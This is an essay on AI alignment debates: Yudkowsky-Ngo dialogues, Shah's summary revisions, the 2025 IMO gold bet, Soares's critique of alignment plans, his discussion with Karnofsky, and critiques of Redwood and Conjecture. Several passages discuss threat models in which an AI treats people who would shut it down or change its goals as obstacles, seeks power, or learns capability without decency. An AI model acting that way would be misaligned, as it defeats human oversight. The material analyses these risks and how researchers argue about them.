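On 12 September Soares added his own summary because he suspected that some of Yudkowsky's points had not got through. He asked Ngo to imagine a plan that would make almost anyone rich. To work so reliably, the plan would have to include ways of dealing with rivals and setbacks, like a laser that refocuses in fog and finds its way around mirrors. People who try to switch an AI off or change its goal are also obstacles to its plan. Soares therefore thought it odd for developers to want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except them.

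Yudkowsky responded "GOOD ANALOGY", which was warmer than anything he wrote about Ngo's summaries. Soares probably found it easier to win his approval because he was Yudkowsky's colleague and agreed with him.

Soares also guessed where the two sides disagreed. He thought Ngo might accept the whole argument and still believe that people could save the world without lasers, using systems closer to GPT-3. He drafted a statement of that view for Ngo to endorse or correct. To try to end the quarrel over wording, he suggested that Ngo say outright that Yudkowsky did not think safe AI was impossible. Yudkowsky could acknowledge that Ngo probably knew this, and that "you can't" was a fair abbreviation of "you can't by default, and we aren't on course to have enough time". This was sensible, because Yudkowsky had already made the same correction several times and was learning nothing new about Ngo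 from it.

### How Shah's summary changed

The transcript runs to more than 20,000 words, so many people learned about the debate from summaries. Shah wrote one for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, and emailed the draft to both men on 6 November. They replied within three hours. The newsletter published the revised version in January, in *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022).

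| Shah's draft | Objection | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| This is Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions | This is his "argument in this dialogue" |
| Expect catastrophe unless people find a way to constrain the goals of an AI's plans | Yudkowsky did not want to rule out other solutions | Expect catastrophe "by default" |
| Ngo thinks narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it | Ngo did not mean only narrow AI, and thought plenty of people would use it destructively | Ngo thinks AI without world-destroying intelligence and agency could help people save the world |
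| Yudkowsky thinks narrow AI probably won't surpass people at alignment research | Yudkowsky said the work is dangerous however the AI does it | Yudkowsky thinks AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly dangerous already |
| Yudkowsky thinks an AI that only states plans might be a small improvement | Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement if the plans could save the world | Shah removed the sentence |

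The change about alignment research was the most important. A critic who had read the draft might have collected evidence that narrow AI systems do good research. Yudkowsky could have accepted all the evidence and replied that such systems would be dangerous.

The first change made the summary less likely to be wrong but also less informative. Shah had asked Yudkowsky whether this was his main argument, one of several independent arguments, or something he rarely thought about. Shah said that without a clear answer he would just call it the argument in this dialogue, and he did. Newsletter readers therefore could not tell whether refuting it would change Yudkowsky's mind, which a critic looking for a crux most needs to know.

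Shah's own opinion, printed below the summary, hardly changed at all. He was in "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger and that high-impact plans require it. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky for three reasons:

- Partial safeguards might hold until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act.
- An AI's goals might turn out good enough without much effort.
- People might agree not to do the riskiest things.

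Shah changed one term between the draft and the newsletter, replacing "narrow AI" with "non-scary AI". The corrections gave readers a fairer account of both men, but they didn't give Shah a reason to reassess either.

He also wished the debate had focused more on whether non-scary AI could do better alignment research than people, which seemed to him a major crux. Ngo had identified nearly the same crux sixteen minutes into the first session.

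### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI would transform the world gradually or abruptly. In a transcript, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discuss such questions at length and look for something to bet on.

Yudkowsky listed events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years, and $10 trillion being spent on training one AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he did not expect many programmers to earn that much, or a model to cost that much before the main danger had passed. Yudkowsky had misjudged Christiano's view on two of the three events, even after arguing with him at length about these matters.

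Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) says that Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest could earn a gold medal under that contest's time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, but Yudkowsky gave no number for this.

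Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% probability and Christiano gave it 8%, and they staked their credibility on the result. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. An observer who had trusted them equally might trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, or Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. Christiano later moved this illustration to a footnote because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

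He also wrote that losing the bet might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds, which matches the size of the bet. But he warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it had little bearing on whether progress is continuous. The two of them had found no clean disagreement on questions that bear on continuity.

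In July 2025 two AI systems reached the gold-medal score. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour daily limit. The Olympiad's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, graded by three former medallists, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), 35 was exactly the threshold for gold, and prices on prediction markets had implied that a gold medal that year was unlikely. Christiano confirmed the result, and a public prediction market on the bet resolved to "yes". Neither model solved the sixth problem, so the outcome to which he had given a 4% chance did not occur in that year's contest.

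Even this bet needed interpretation. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which would allow attempts after the contest. On the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano published long rules for when he would concede. The rules allowed no partial credit, for instance, and barred anyone from adjusting the system after seeing the problems. He would have given the looser version a probability of about 10%. The difference did not matter in the end, because the results came in July.

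It is less clear how much Yudkowsky's bit is worth. Christiano wrote on the same page that he had first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate within a week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew as a competitor, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the subject they differed on most. He added that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. AI systems have since gone far beyond Olympiad problems, so 16% now looks much too low as well.

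### Were the debates worth the hours?

The first two sessions took about 20 person-hours, including Soares's time but not the time spent writing or correcting summaries. The following year, Christiano and Alfour found a crux in two hours, though they already had these transcripts to draw on.

At the end of the second session, Ngo said he had a much better outline of Yudkowsky's views on consequentialism, though not of their details. Soares found the discussions slightly better than he had expected. Yudkowsky did not know whether they would help, but preferred them to "saying nothing". Two months later, Yudkowsky regretted part of the format. Ngo had come with questions, but Yudkowsky had come prepared with guesses about what was stopping Ngo, so he often seemed to dodge the questions. He thought it would have looked better if both had begun by stating their positions. In the later public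 exchange, Ngo wrote that he endorsed one of his follow-up comments more than his claims in the original debate.

Shah's newsletter provides the strongest evidence that the transcripts clarified the dispute. Shah accepted most of Yudkowsky's account of why powerful planning is dangerous, which an outsider might not have expected from an optimist, and he could say where he disagreed. He expected AI systems to improve smoothly from shallow rules of thumb to consequentialist planning, whereas he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. That disagreement is a much better target for research than the general question of how hard alignment is.

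The complaint that the debates were long and inconclusive is also well supported. One reader of the bet's terms had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". There seems to be no record of anyone starting or dropping a line of research because of the conversations. Soares wrote that he put almost none of his effort into aligning systems like GPT-3, and asked whether Ngo put nearly all of his effort into it. Neither suggested a result that would make him switch.

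Ngo and Yudkowsky could have compared predictions earlier. In the second hour of their first session, Ngo proposed comparing what they each expected AI to be able to do over the next few years. Yudkowsky replied to another part of Ngo's message, and they went on to discuss whether being a chief executive requires more than pattern recognition.

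## Do summaries approved by both sides lead to better exchanges?

Nate Soares, who had moderated the MIRI debates, later took part in two exchanges that differed in whether both sides approved the summary. In July 2022 he criticised more than a dozen alignment plans, describing them in his own words and showing few of the descriptions to the people behind the plans. Later that year he argued with Holden Karnofsky on Slack, and Karnofsky then wrote a summary that they revised until both were reasonably happy with it. Soares was the critic in the first exchange, but in the second Karnofsky was mostly summarising and questioning him, so the comparison is rough.

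### Ten imaginary colleagues

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares judged each plan by whether it dealt with what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects an AI's abilities to at some point start working far outside the situations it was trained on, while whatever kept its goals in line will not carry over in the same way. He compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet humans invented birth control once they were capable enough.

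Most of the post consists of dialogues, ten with imaginary versions of his colleagues and one assembled from real quotations. These three drew some of the most detailed replies:

- An imaginary Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests training AI systems to be truthful, so that developers can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares answers that nobody knows how to make an AI keep any chosen goal through the sharp left turn, even a simple one like making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond.
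- An imaginary Ryan Greenblatt explains eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a project of Christiano's organisation, ARC. Developers would train a second system alongside the first to report what the first one knows, and so catch any thought of deception early. Soares answers that the first system may begin to think in concepts that the second cannot follow.
- An imaginary Richard Ngo or Rohin Shah, whom Soares labels "a fairly straw version", has no specific plan except to train the AI with the problem in mind and hope for the best. Soares answers that this does not even start to engage with the issue.

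Soares warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals and rounding them to "stupider versions of themselves". He apologised to anyone he had misrepresented, called everyone he criticised commendable, and admitted putting less effort into passing their ideological Turing tests than would be virtuous. But readers can't tell from such general warnings which sentences to distrust.

He explained in the footnotes to *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that he had shown only a few dialogues to the people concerned, because doing so delayed the post and he had several others to publish. Ideally he would have revised every dialogue until he could pass everyone's test. After one section caused a delay, he decided that this was not worth the time, and hoped that people would correct him in the comments.

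### What the proponents corrected

They did. At least eight people whose work Soares had described, or who had worked on the same project, replied.

| Reply from | Correction to the description | Objection to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano (ELK) | The reporter is not a separate AI that decodes the first one | Soares gives no concrete case in which the method fails |
| A colleague on ELK | The team would not rely on asking an AI whether it is deceiving people, because it might not know | It is hard to work on the sharp left turn separately from the rest of the training method |
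| Cotton-Barratt (truthful AI) | The proposal was not an attempt at the hard part of alignment | Not everyone should tackle the hard part directly |
| A co-author (truthful AI) | The paper said that truthful AI would run into many of the same difficulties | None |
| John Wentworth (how AI systems represent concepts) | He has never spent much time on describing human values | None |
| Stuart Armstrong (extending goals to new situations) | Asking people to label unclear cases is a minor part of the method | None |
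| Shah | His plan is to make oversight as strong as possible, including oversight of the AI's reasoning | The sharp left turn is unlikely |
| Ngo | He is worried too, and doubts only that Soares should be so confident | There is probably more leeway than Soares thinks, and unexpected ideas may help |

All eight corrected the description, and five also disputed the argument. Counting the corrections equally is misleading, because Christiano's took up a sentence or two of a very long reply about the argument, while Wentworth's reply was entirely about what he works on.

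Several of the corrections were also consistent with Soares's main conclusion that few people were working on the sharp left turn. In a footnote, he counted at least nine approaches that assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it, and four or five that might tackle it. Cotton-Barratt confirmed that truthful AI was not an attempt to tackle it. Shah agreed that his plans did not engage much with the sharp left turn, because he did not expect it to happen.

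The corrections changed the charge against the researchers. Soares had written that Cotton-Barratt was "just failing to engage with this hard problem". Cotton-Barratt replied that Soares could berate him for choosing other work, but not for missing the point. He said he could not yet see the hard part clearly and feared that anything he did on it now would turn out to be irrelevant. Soares could have argued with that reason if he had known it. Shah's correction was more useful, because it showed that he and Soares disagreed about whether the sharp left turn was likely, rather than about whether a particular method would survive it.

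Armstrong's reply is surprising because the section on his work was the one with real quotations. He and his colleague Rebecca Gorman had asked Soares to quote them instead of paraphrasing, and Soares quoted them at length but then reduced their work to a sentence about getting image classifiers to ask for labels. Armstrong apologised for having "again failed to communicate" and explained that the main aim was for an AI to generate several possible extensions of its goals, at least some of them safe for humanity. The quotations were accurate, but Soares needed to have his one-sentence summary checked as well, because he aimed his criticism at that.

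The replies about ELK also show how hard it can be to find someone who can approve a summary. One member of the team wrote that ELK was not intended to address the sharp left turn. Another person replying on the project's behalf disagreed, because the sharp left turn could stop a method that works on questions people can answer from working on questions they can't. Soares could not have written a description of ELK's purpose that satisfied both until they had resolved that disagreement.

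Soares had run into something similar that spring, when he tried to summarise Greenblatt's research agenda, which drew heavily on Christiano's. Soares wrote down what he understood, Greenblatt responded, and they repeated this a few times. They ended with a conditional statement listing circumstances in which this family of plans would offer little hope. Greenblatt tentatively accepted it, but Christiano did not. The document sat in Soares's drafts folder for so long that he lowered his standards to publish it.

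### Christiano asks for an example

Christiano's long reply was mainly about Soares's own position. He suspected that he understood MIRI's views better than almost anyone outside it, but he still could not find a concrete argument for the sharp left turn. Researchers at ARC wrote down specific ways an AI's abilities might extend beyond its training, such as longer chains of logical deduction or learning by trial and error after release, and then checked whether a proposed method would still work. He asked Soares for an example in which ELK would fail, and called the description of the sharp left turn "too vague to be helpful" for that purpose.

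Getting Soares's description of ELK approved in advance would not have answered this objection. Christiano needed a better account of Soares's own view, which people seldom have in mind when they recommend approved summaries.

Wentworth defended Soares with a summary of Christiano's view that Wentworth himself called uncharitable. He wrote that Christiano assumed that finding a concrete version of the problem is not the hard part. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant being able to give examples of the difficulty and of the approaches it defeats, not formalising it. The two went on to argue about whether researchers should trust a recurring intuition before they have such examples. This was a better argument than the one about labels and image classifiers, and Wentworth's unfair paraphrase, which Christiano corrected in public, had helped to start it.

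Readers disagreed about whether Soares should have published. One would have been embarrassed to criticise imaginary paraphrases when the researchers' real texts were available, and thought critics need not pass an ideological Turing test as long as they quote what they are attacking. Another was glad that Soares had not waited until he could pass everyone's test, because researchers who never criticise one another can waste a lot of time.

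### The summary by Karnofsky and Soares

In late 2022, Soares told Karnofsky that a draft series of essays on AI risk had left out one of the main difficulties of alignment. Karnofsky wanted to understand what Soares meant, and *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, March 2023) sets out the result of their discussion.

The summary makes clear whose view each part describes and includes Soares's verdicts. He called the opening section "broadly right" and broadly endorsed the account of his argument, though he would have worded some of it differently. These verdicts are more informative than a simple yes because they separate his agreement with the substance from his reservations about the wording.

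The two men agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful enough to disempower people, seeks things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources and protection from shutdown, and does not reliably avoid obviously unintended and dangerous actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that developers would probably create such an AI if they mostly rewarded impressive results that people could not have produced. They disagreed about whether gentler training could produce an AI that did important research safely.

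To find out why, Karnofsky invented a training method that he considered near the safe end of the range:

1. Developers build a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 and train it to predict text.
2. At some point it becomes able to do the work of a leading alignment researcher.
3. Developers use about ten rounds of reward training to make it act exactly as one such researcher, Alice, would act.

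Both men accepted that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe, but Soares thought this method would almost certainly produce something else. At first the model would learn easy facts, such as Alice's favourite colour. To predict what she does when she is stuck on a problem that nobody has solved, it would have to learn how people get unstuck. They ask what they are trying to achieve, look for knowledge and options that would help with almost anything, and remove obstacles. A model that had not learned these habits would copy Alice's mannerisms but make no progress on the problem.

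Alice's decency would be harder to learn from the same data. Even if she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she would not murder strangers for their money, because that would be a poor way to get paperclips. The model can therefore predict her behaviour without learning why she behaves well. In research unlike anything in its training, it can detect and correct faults in its problem-solving because they limit its options, but nothing similar would correct its faults in decency. Soares therefore expected a long phase in which the model was capable enough to be dangerous but not yet safe.

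Karnofsky thought this possible but much less likely. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI not to do egregiously awful things. He also thought an AI might do excellent alignment research while being dumb in many other ways, and without reflecting in ways that change its goals. This second point was perhaps the more important crux, because if Soares was right about it, Karnofsky would find reliable good behaviour much less plausible.

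Karnofsky and Soares also gave numbers, which Christiano and Alfour had not done for their main crux. If the imaginary method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think humanity might get lucky. At 10% or less, he would think humanity needed a breakthrough. Soares was about 85% confident in the difficulty he had described. Karnofsky could imagine someone who had studied the question more closely being perhaps 70% confident.

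Soares added that his extreme pessimism came from thinking there are many separate ways to fail, not from being nearly certain of claims like this one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this difficulty has an 85% chance of being fatal and four other, independent difficulties have a 50% chance each. The chance of disaster is then about 99%. If Karnofsky proved that this difficulty did not exist, the chance would still be about 94%. The summary isolates an important disagreement, but settling it might hardly change Soares's view of the future.

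### What would change their minds

Karnofsky proposed that Soares should move towards Karnofsky's view if AI systems trained much as they were in early 2023 became the main contributors to a piece of alignment research at least as impressive as the weaker items on a list Karnofsky supplied. In this scenario, some of these systems would still seem silly in important ways, and nothing terrible would have happened. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AI systems were regularly lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable in alignment.

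Soares thought it good to be this explicit, but was less hopeful of a clear signal because he considered a lot of admired alignment work obviously hopeless. Karnofsky saw that if an AI wrote a paper that impressed only him, each man would see the paper as support for his own view. They would have done better to name a judge. Karnofsky also doubted that he could propose any such test for the other crux, since Soares expected an AI's good behaviour to fail only in situations too exotic to observe beforehand.

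When Karnofsky asked where the 85% came from, Soares described an imaginary game. Soares would propose a way for the trained model to go wrong, Karnofsky would point to training data that should have prevented it, and they would continue until one of them had to say something far-fetched. Soares had played this against himself and usually expected to win, though he suspected that this was a frustrating answer. Two readers asked to see them play a few rounds, which would have given outsiders something to judge besides Soares's confidence.

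Karnofsky said he had not understood this argument before. He now found it more reasonable than the arguments he had previously heard for the same conclusion, and thought alignment could plausibly turn out to be very hard for this reason. He wasn't sure whether his overall estimate of the danger had changed at all. The summary records no change in Soares's view. The discussion improved Karnofsky's understanding but brought the two only slightly closer to agreement.

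In the summary, which Soares reviewed in full, Karnofsky still wrote that he did not really trust Soares to have considered the question as carefully as Soares believed. Soares had no reason to demand a correction, because the remark described Karnofsky's opinion, not Soares's. This is some evidence against the fear that proponents will use approval to remove criticism, though Soares had agreed to take part and Karnofsky controlled the text.

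### How readers used it

A LessWrong curator wrote that this might be the best public write-up of a double crux they knew of. Another reader was puzzled because Karnofsky never used the term, but accepted that he and Soares had made the mental moves it describes.

The comments were mostly about the argument. One researcher had spent several weeks trying to prove something that turned out to be false, and used this experience to explain how giving up on a research path makes people ask why they wanted the result. An AI that asked this about the goals people had given it might look for loopholes. The researcher thought such moves were less central to research than Soares did, and so gave the argument less weight. Someone else asked whether a human who thought a hundred times faster would be safe. Karnofsky thought so, but others were unsure, because people who reflect a lot sometimes reach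 crazy conclusions.

A later reviewer restated the dispute and concluded that neither side had a decisive case, but that it would be deeply unwise to ignore the danger without much stronger arguments. The reviewer could not find Karnofsky's reason for thinking that avoiding catastrophe is fairly easy to learn, and had to guess at it. Karnofsky had spent most of the summary explaining Soares's view and had said little to support his own. Ngo had a similar problem in 2021, when he ended up writing the summaries for both sides. A critic who carefully explains someone else's view should explain their own at similar length.

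### What else differed between the two exchanges

The difference between the eight corrections in 2022 and the discussion in 2023 doesn't show that approval improved the exchange. Soares had described the work of a large group of people, any of whom could object, while Karnofsky described two people who had both already read the text. Complaints about Karnofsky's description would have been rare even if approval had done nothing for the quality of the argument.

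The exchanges also differed in subject and format. Soares covered many plans briefly in order to criticise how the field spent its time, whereas Karnofsky examined one difficulty. Karnofsky also began by asking to understand it, and Soares was willing to keep answering. Such goodwill may produce both an approved summary and a good discussion. Nobody can tell from two exchanges how much the approval itself contributed.

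It is clearer that approved summaries take more time. Karnofsky thought that he and Soares had probably spent more time on the summary than on the exchange, and considered this sensible because condensing an argument exposes misunderstandings. About three months or more passed between the first discussion and publication. At three months each, eleven such summaries written one after another would have taken Soares nearly three years, and would also have taken time from everyone he was criticising. The summary covered one of Karnofsky's two biggest disagreements with Soares and Yudkowsky, but not the sharp left turn, which he named as probably the other.

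Soares's unapproved post produced some similar results much sooner. Cotton-Barratt had replied by 13 July, a day after the first comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Shah's reply identified a crux. But this happened only because the proponents took the time to read and answer the post, so Soares saved time partly by leaving work to them. Readers who skipped the comments were also left with the wrong descriptions.

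### Eleven points of agreement

Two groups of forecasters instead used a joint text to record what they had in common. In April 2025 one group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then rapidly transforms the world. The same month, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. MacKenzie's *Live Debate* announced an online debate on 6 May between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*.

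That July, Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* authors attended a two-day workshop with Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist. They looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a statement from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented them. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it on 12 November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The table gives the main points of agreement and dispute from the Asterisk version.

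| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI, which can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and cheaper | It will probably not arrive before 2029. If it arrived within a decade, AI would no longer be a normal technology | Whether it will. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035; the other side expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
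| Existing benchmarks | AI could outscore human experts on them by 2027 or 2028 | How much this says about real work |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and developers need other safeguards as well | Whether other safeguards would hold against strong AGI |
| AI that automates AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause an explosion in abilities or meet limits such as a lack of real-world data |

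They also agreed that governments should learn more about the industry, that outsiders should audit AI developers, and that current AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

The first row is the most helpful because it contains a shared if-then statement, which is what Sabien counted as success in a double crux session. In it, Kapoor and Narayanan granted that strong AGI would be disruptive. They mainly doubted that anyone would develop and deploy it so soon. Before that statement, a reader might have thought they expected strong AGI to have mild effects, and a critic might have argued against them for a point they already accepted.

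Other agreements depend on loose wording. Both sides thought it "possible" that AI would beat the benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but "possible" could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance. Sherman Kent's analysts had the same problem with the phrase "serious possibility". Both sides also thought AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, but one side expected it to become more important than any technology ever developed. Joint authors can all accept a sentence that hides a disagreement, though these authors usually stated the disagreement in the next paragraph. They even recorded that the *AI 2027* authors "only barely" accepted the point about 2029.

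The statement did not report that the discussions had changed anyone's mind. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates had moved later since April, but they attributed this to events and improvements in their forecasting model. One reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view, which the statement did not answer. Its authors considered it an important research task to find measures that could distinguish the two futures, and wrote that they were already working on some together. Such measures would be the best sign that the statement had influenced later work, because either side could keep repeating the eleven points without testing anything. Parts of Kapoor and Narayanan's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discuss why a "middle ground" is hard to find and why people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

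### A review that nobody approved

Clara Collier, who edited the common-ground statement for publication, had been in a more typical dispute two months earlier. She reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Collier wrote that their argument depended on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had scarcely defended the idea.

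Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Collier had missed the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but they deliberately wrote the book's main scenario around an AI that cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control, to show that their argument works without one. Harms went through a list of the book's central claims and found none that required an intelligence explosion.

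Collier accepted in the comments that she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it was inaccurate. She stood by the narrower claim that the argument depends on a radical break between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. Without one, she argued, researchers could learn from the earlier systems, and the book could not show that every current technique is certain to fail. She would have agreed with a book that called the risk unacceptably high.

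This moved the dispute to a better question. Harms had already suggested that the two might share a crux over whether humanity gets only one attempt, and had tried to steelman Collier's view. In Harms's version, people practise on weaker AI systems and are ready when a much stronger one arrives. But Harms argued that practising on a system too weak to take over the world is not an attempt at the real problem. Collier objected that taking over the world does not depend on intelligence alone. An AI might surpass human experts and still fail because biological experiments take time, or because people respond well.

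To show that the book's scenario contains a sudden break, Collier wrote that its fictional AI, Sable, develops a private language of thought and realises for the first time that it wants new skills. Another commenter replied that engineers had built the private language into Sable's design, and that earlier versions had probably had the same wish. The commenter thought Collier could reasonably call the story discontinuous but had got the details wrong.

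A check before publication might have caught the first mistake and the details about Sable. But Harms was not one of the book's authors, and in places had to guess what Yudkowsky would say. Yudkowsky and Soares could have confirmed that they do not think their argument needs an intelligence explosion, but that would not have settled whether it does, because people can be wrong about what their own arguments depend on. Collier's narrower claim is about what the argument depends on, so she could describe their beliefs accurately and still make that claim, whether or not they agreed with it.

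## Should critics need the proponents' approval before they publish?

Critics of alignment research mostly decide for themselves whether to check with proponents before publishing. No rule required Clara Collier to show her review to Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, and it appeared with a claim that she later called inaccurate. A strict rule would forbid critics to publish until the proponents had approved the summary of their view. A milder rule would only require critics to send the proponents a draft and wait before publishing.

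### What approval would add

Corrections seldom reach everyone who read the mistake. If Soares had checked his 2022 descriptions of alignment plans with their proponents before publishing, even readers who skipped the comments would have seen the right version.

Approval would also make criticism harder to dodge, because a proponent who has accepted a summary can't later say that the critic misread the view. Bensinger considered that reply too easy. Readers would know which statements both sides accept, and could concentrate on the rest.

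A milder rule, which lets proponents point out mistakes but not stop publication, gives most of the first benefit. The strict rule adds the proponents' signed approval, but it also lets them block publication.

### What proponents could do with a veto

The debate safety case has four authors. If each independently had an 80% chance of accepting a fair summary, all four would accept it only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), even if everyone acted in good faith. Proponents may also disagree about what their agenda is for, as people who worked on ELK did in public. A critic can instead ask one named person, or publish each person's verdict on the summary, as Karnofsky did with Soares's. But if the critic may publish despite an author's objection, the proponents no longer have a veto.

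Proponents could also approve only wording that is too vague to criticize, such as "debate may help to make some systems safer". The critic can ask what result would make the sentence false. If the proponents can't name one, the critic should quote a more definite claim from the proponents' published work.

An agenda may change while the critic waits for approval, and its proponents could then ask for a new summary each time. Critics can prevent this by dating the summary and listing the documents it covers. Proponents can add that they have since changed their minds, but they can't make the critic start again. A deadline for replies deals with delay, which may not be deliberate, since a busy researcher who always means to reply next week can hold up a critique as long as one who refuses.

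The objection that needing approval burdens some critics more than others is harder to answer. A colleague can get a summary approved over lunch, while an outsider has to persuade a busy stranger to read it. The 22 forecasters who argued about AI risk spent about 1,200 hours on it with a funder's support, and most outsiders have a few evenings. Anonymous critics can write to the proponents from a pseudonymous account, but every exchange gives more clues about who they are. People who may later want a job or a grant from the organisation they are criticising have the most reason to stay anonymous, and they often know the most.

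### The Redwood critique

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (Omega, 2023) is a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum by two anonymous people, one of them an AI safety researcher. In March 2023 they criticised Redwood Research, a non-profit that had received about $21 million, for its modest output, its lack of senior machine-learning researchers and its work culture.

The critics sent Redwood a draft and thanked it for its corrections, but did not ask for its approval. Their post doesn't say how long Redwood had to respond. It prints two of Redwood's objections next to the passages they dispute. Redwood denied that its leaders gave work culture a low priority, and it considered a different piece of its research the most important. The critics changed several more passages after publication.

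| What the post said | Who questioned it | What the critics did |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood had far more money than any other non-profit lab with the same main funder | A reader who knew that OpenAI had received $30 million from that funder as a non-profit | Added the grant and explained why they thought it a poor comparison |
| Redwood had received $20 million from that funder | Redwood's chief executive, after a reader treated it all as research money | Made it clearer that about a third had paid for a shared office |
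| A project to stop a language model from ever describing injuries had failed predictably | An academic adviser, who thought the problem well chosen but the team slow to drop bad approaches | Agreed about the choice of problem and rewrote the passage |
| An incident had happened at the shared office | The person who had reported it, when the critics checked with them after publication | Removed it, because it had happened elsewhere |

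Redwood had seen the draft, but the mistake about funding remained until a stranger noticed it. The critic who replied had not known that OpenAI was ever a non-profit, and Redwood had no special reason to know what other labs had received. Proponents are the best people to check an account of their own views, but not necessarily the rest of a critique. Omega wrote in the comments that the post had taken at least 50 hours and that reviewers from outside Redwood would have caught some of the points readers raised.

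### The Conjecture critique

In June 2023 the same critics criticized Conjecture, the company that had hosted the discussion between Christiano and Alfour. This time they sent the draft to outside researchers as well as the company. They called Conjecture's research low quality, questioned whether its chief executive could be trusted, and advised most people to work elsewhere.

Conjecture called the draft "a hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. It offered to respond in detail if the critics rewrote the post, preferably as questions about its actual views. It complained that they had ignored its current research and relied mostly on confidential discussions with funders from 2022. The critics replied that over 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions. They refused to rewrite it, but they removed some figures about growth plans and a reference to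 one conversation, made the tone more neutral, and made it clearer that the chief executive had publicly admitted an old mistake. They also printed Conjecture's letter in full below the post.

If critics had needed approval, this post would not have appeared. That might have been fairer to Conjecture in one respect, because some accusations came from confidential sources and the company could not answer details it never saw. But much of the post was about published research, which readers could judge for themselves. Conjecture's complaint about its current work also shows how a veto could protect secrecy. The company had withheld details of that work under its policy on dangerous information, so the critics had little to summarise. With a veto, it could have rejected any account of the work as incomplete.

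One commenter thought it unfair to fault Conjecture's posts for falling short of a conference paper, because the researchers had presented them as early results from a quick search for a promising direction. Another asked how funders could judge a group if not by its output. The two also disagreed about whether advice not to work somewhere needs unusually strong evidence. The second commenter argued that it needs no more evidence than advice to work there. Within a few comments, and without anyone having approved a summary, the first moved from "this was unjustified" to wanting different wording. The critics later reworded their advice and explained who might still be a good fit for the company.

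In *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it's reception*, one of the critics explains that the outside reviewers had not prevented the hostile response because they knew the field too well to notice what ordinary readers would misunderstand. The critics planned to recruit "typical" readers next time. The post had taken many weekends, and this critic found the days after publication hard, partly because some commenters seemed to suspect deception. The critics had announced that their next critique would be of Anthropic, and a reader later wrote that they were sorry the series had not continued. Nobody can tell whether a lighter process would have kept it going, but the same two unpaid people had to carry out every extra check.

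*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply to the series, objects to the critics' anonymity, which approval would not have addressed. It accepts anonymity for whistleblowers, but appeals to the right to face one's accuser and says it is "a very obvious vector for abuse" for unnamed people to suggest that an organisation should stop hiring until it has answered them. Even if Conjecture had approved every sentence about its research, readers still would not have known whether the critics worked for a rival. A third party who knew the critics' names could have told readers this without identifying them.

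### Kaufman's week

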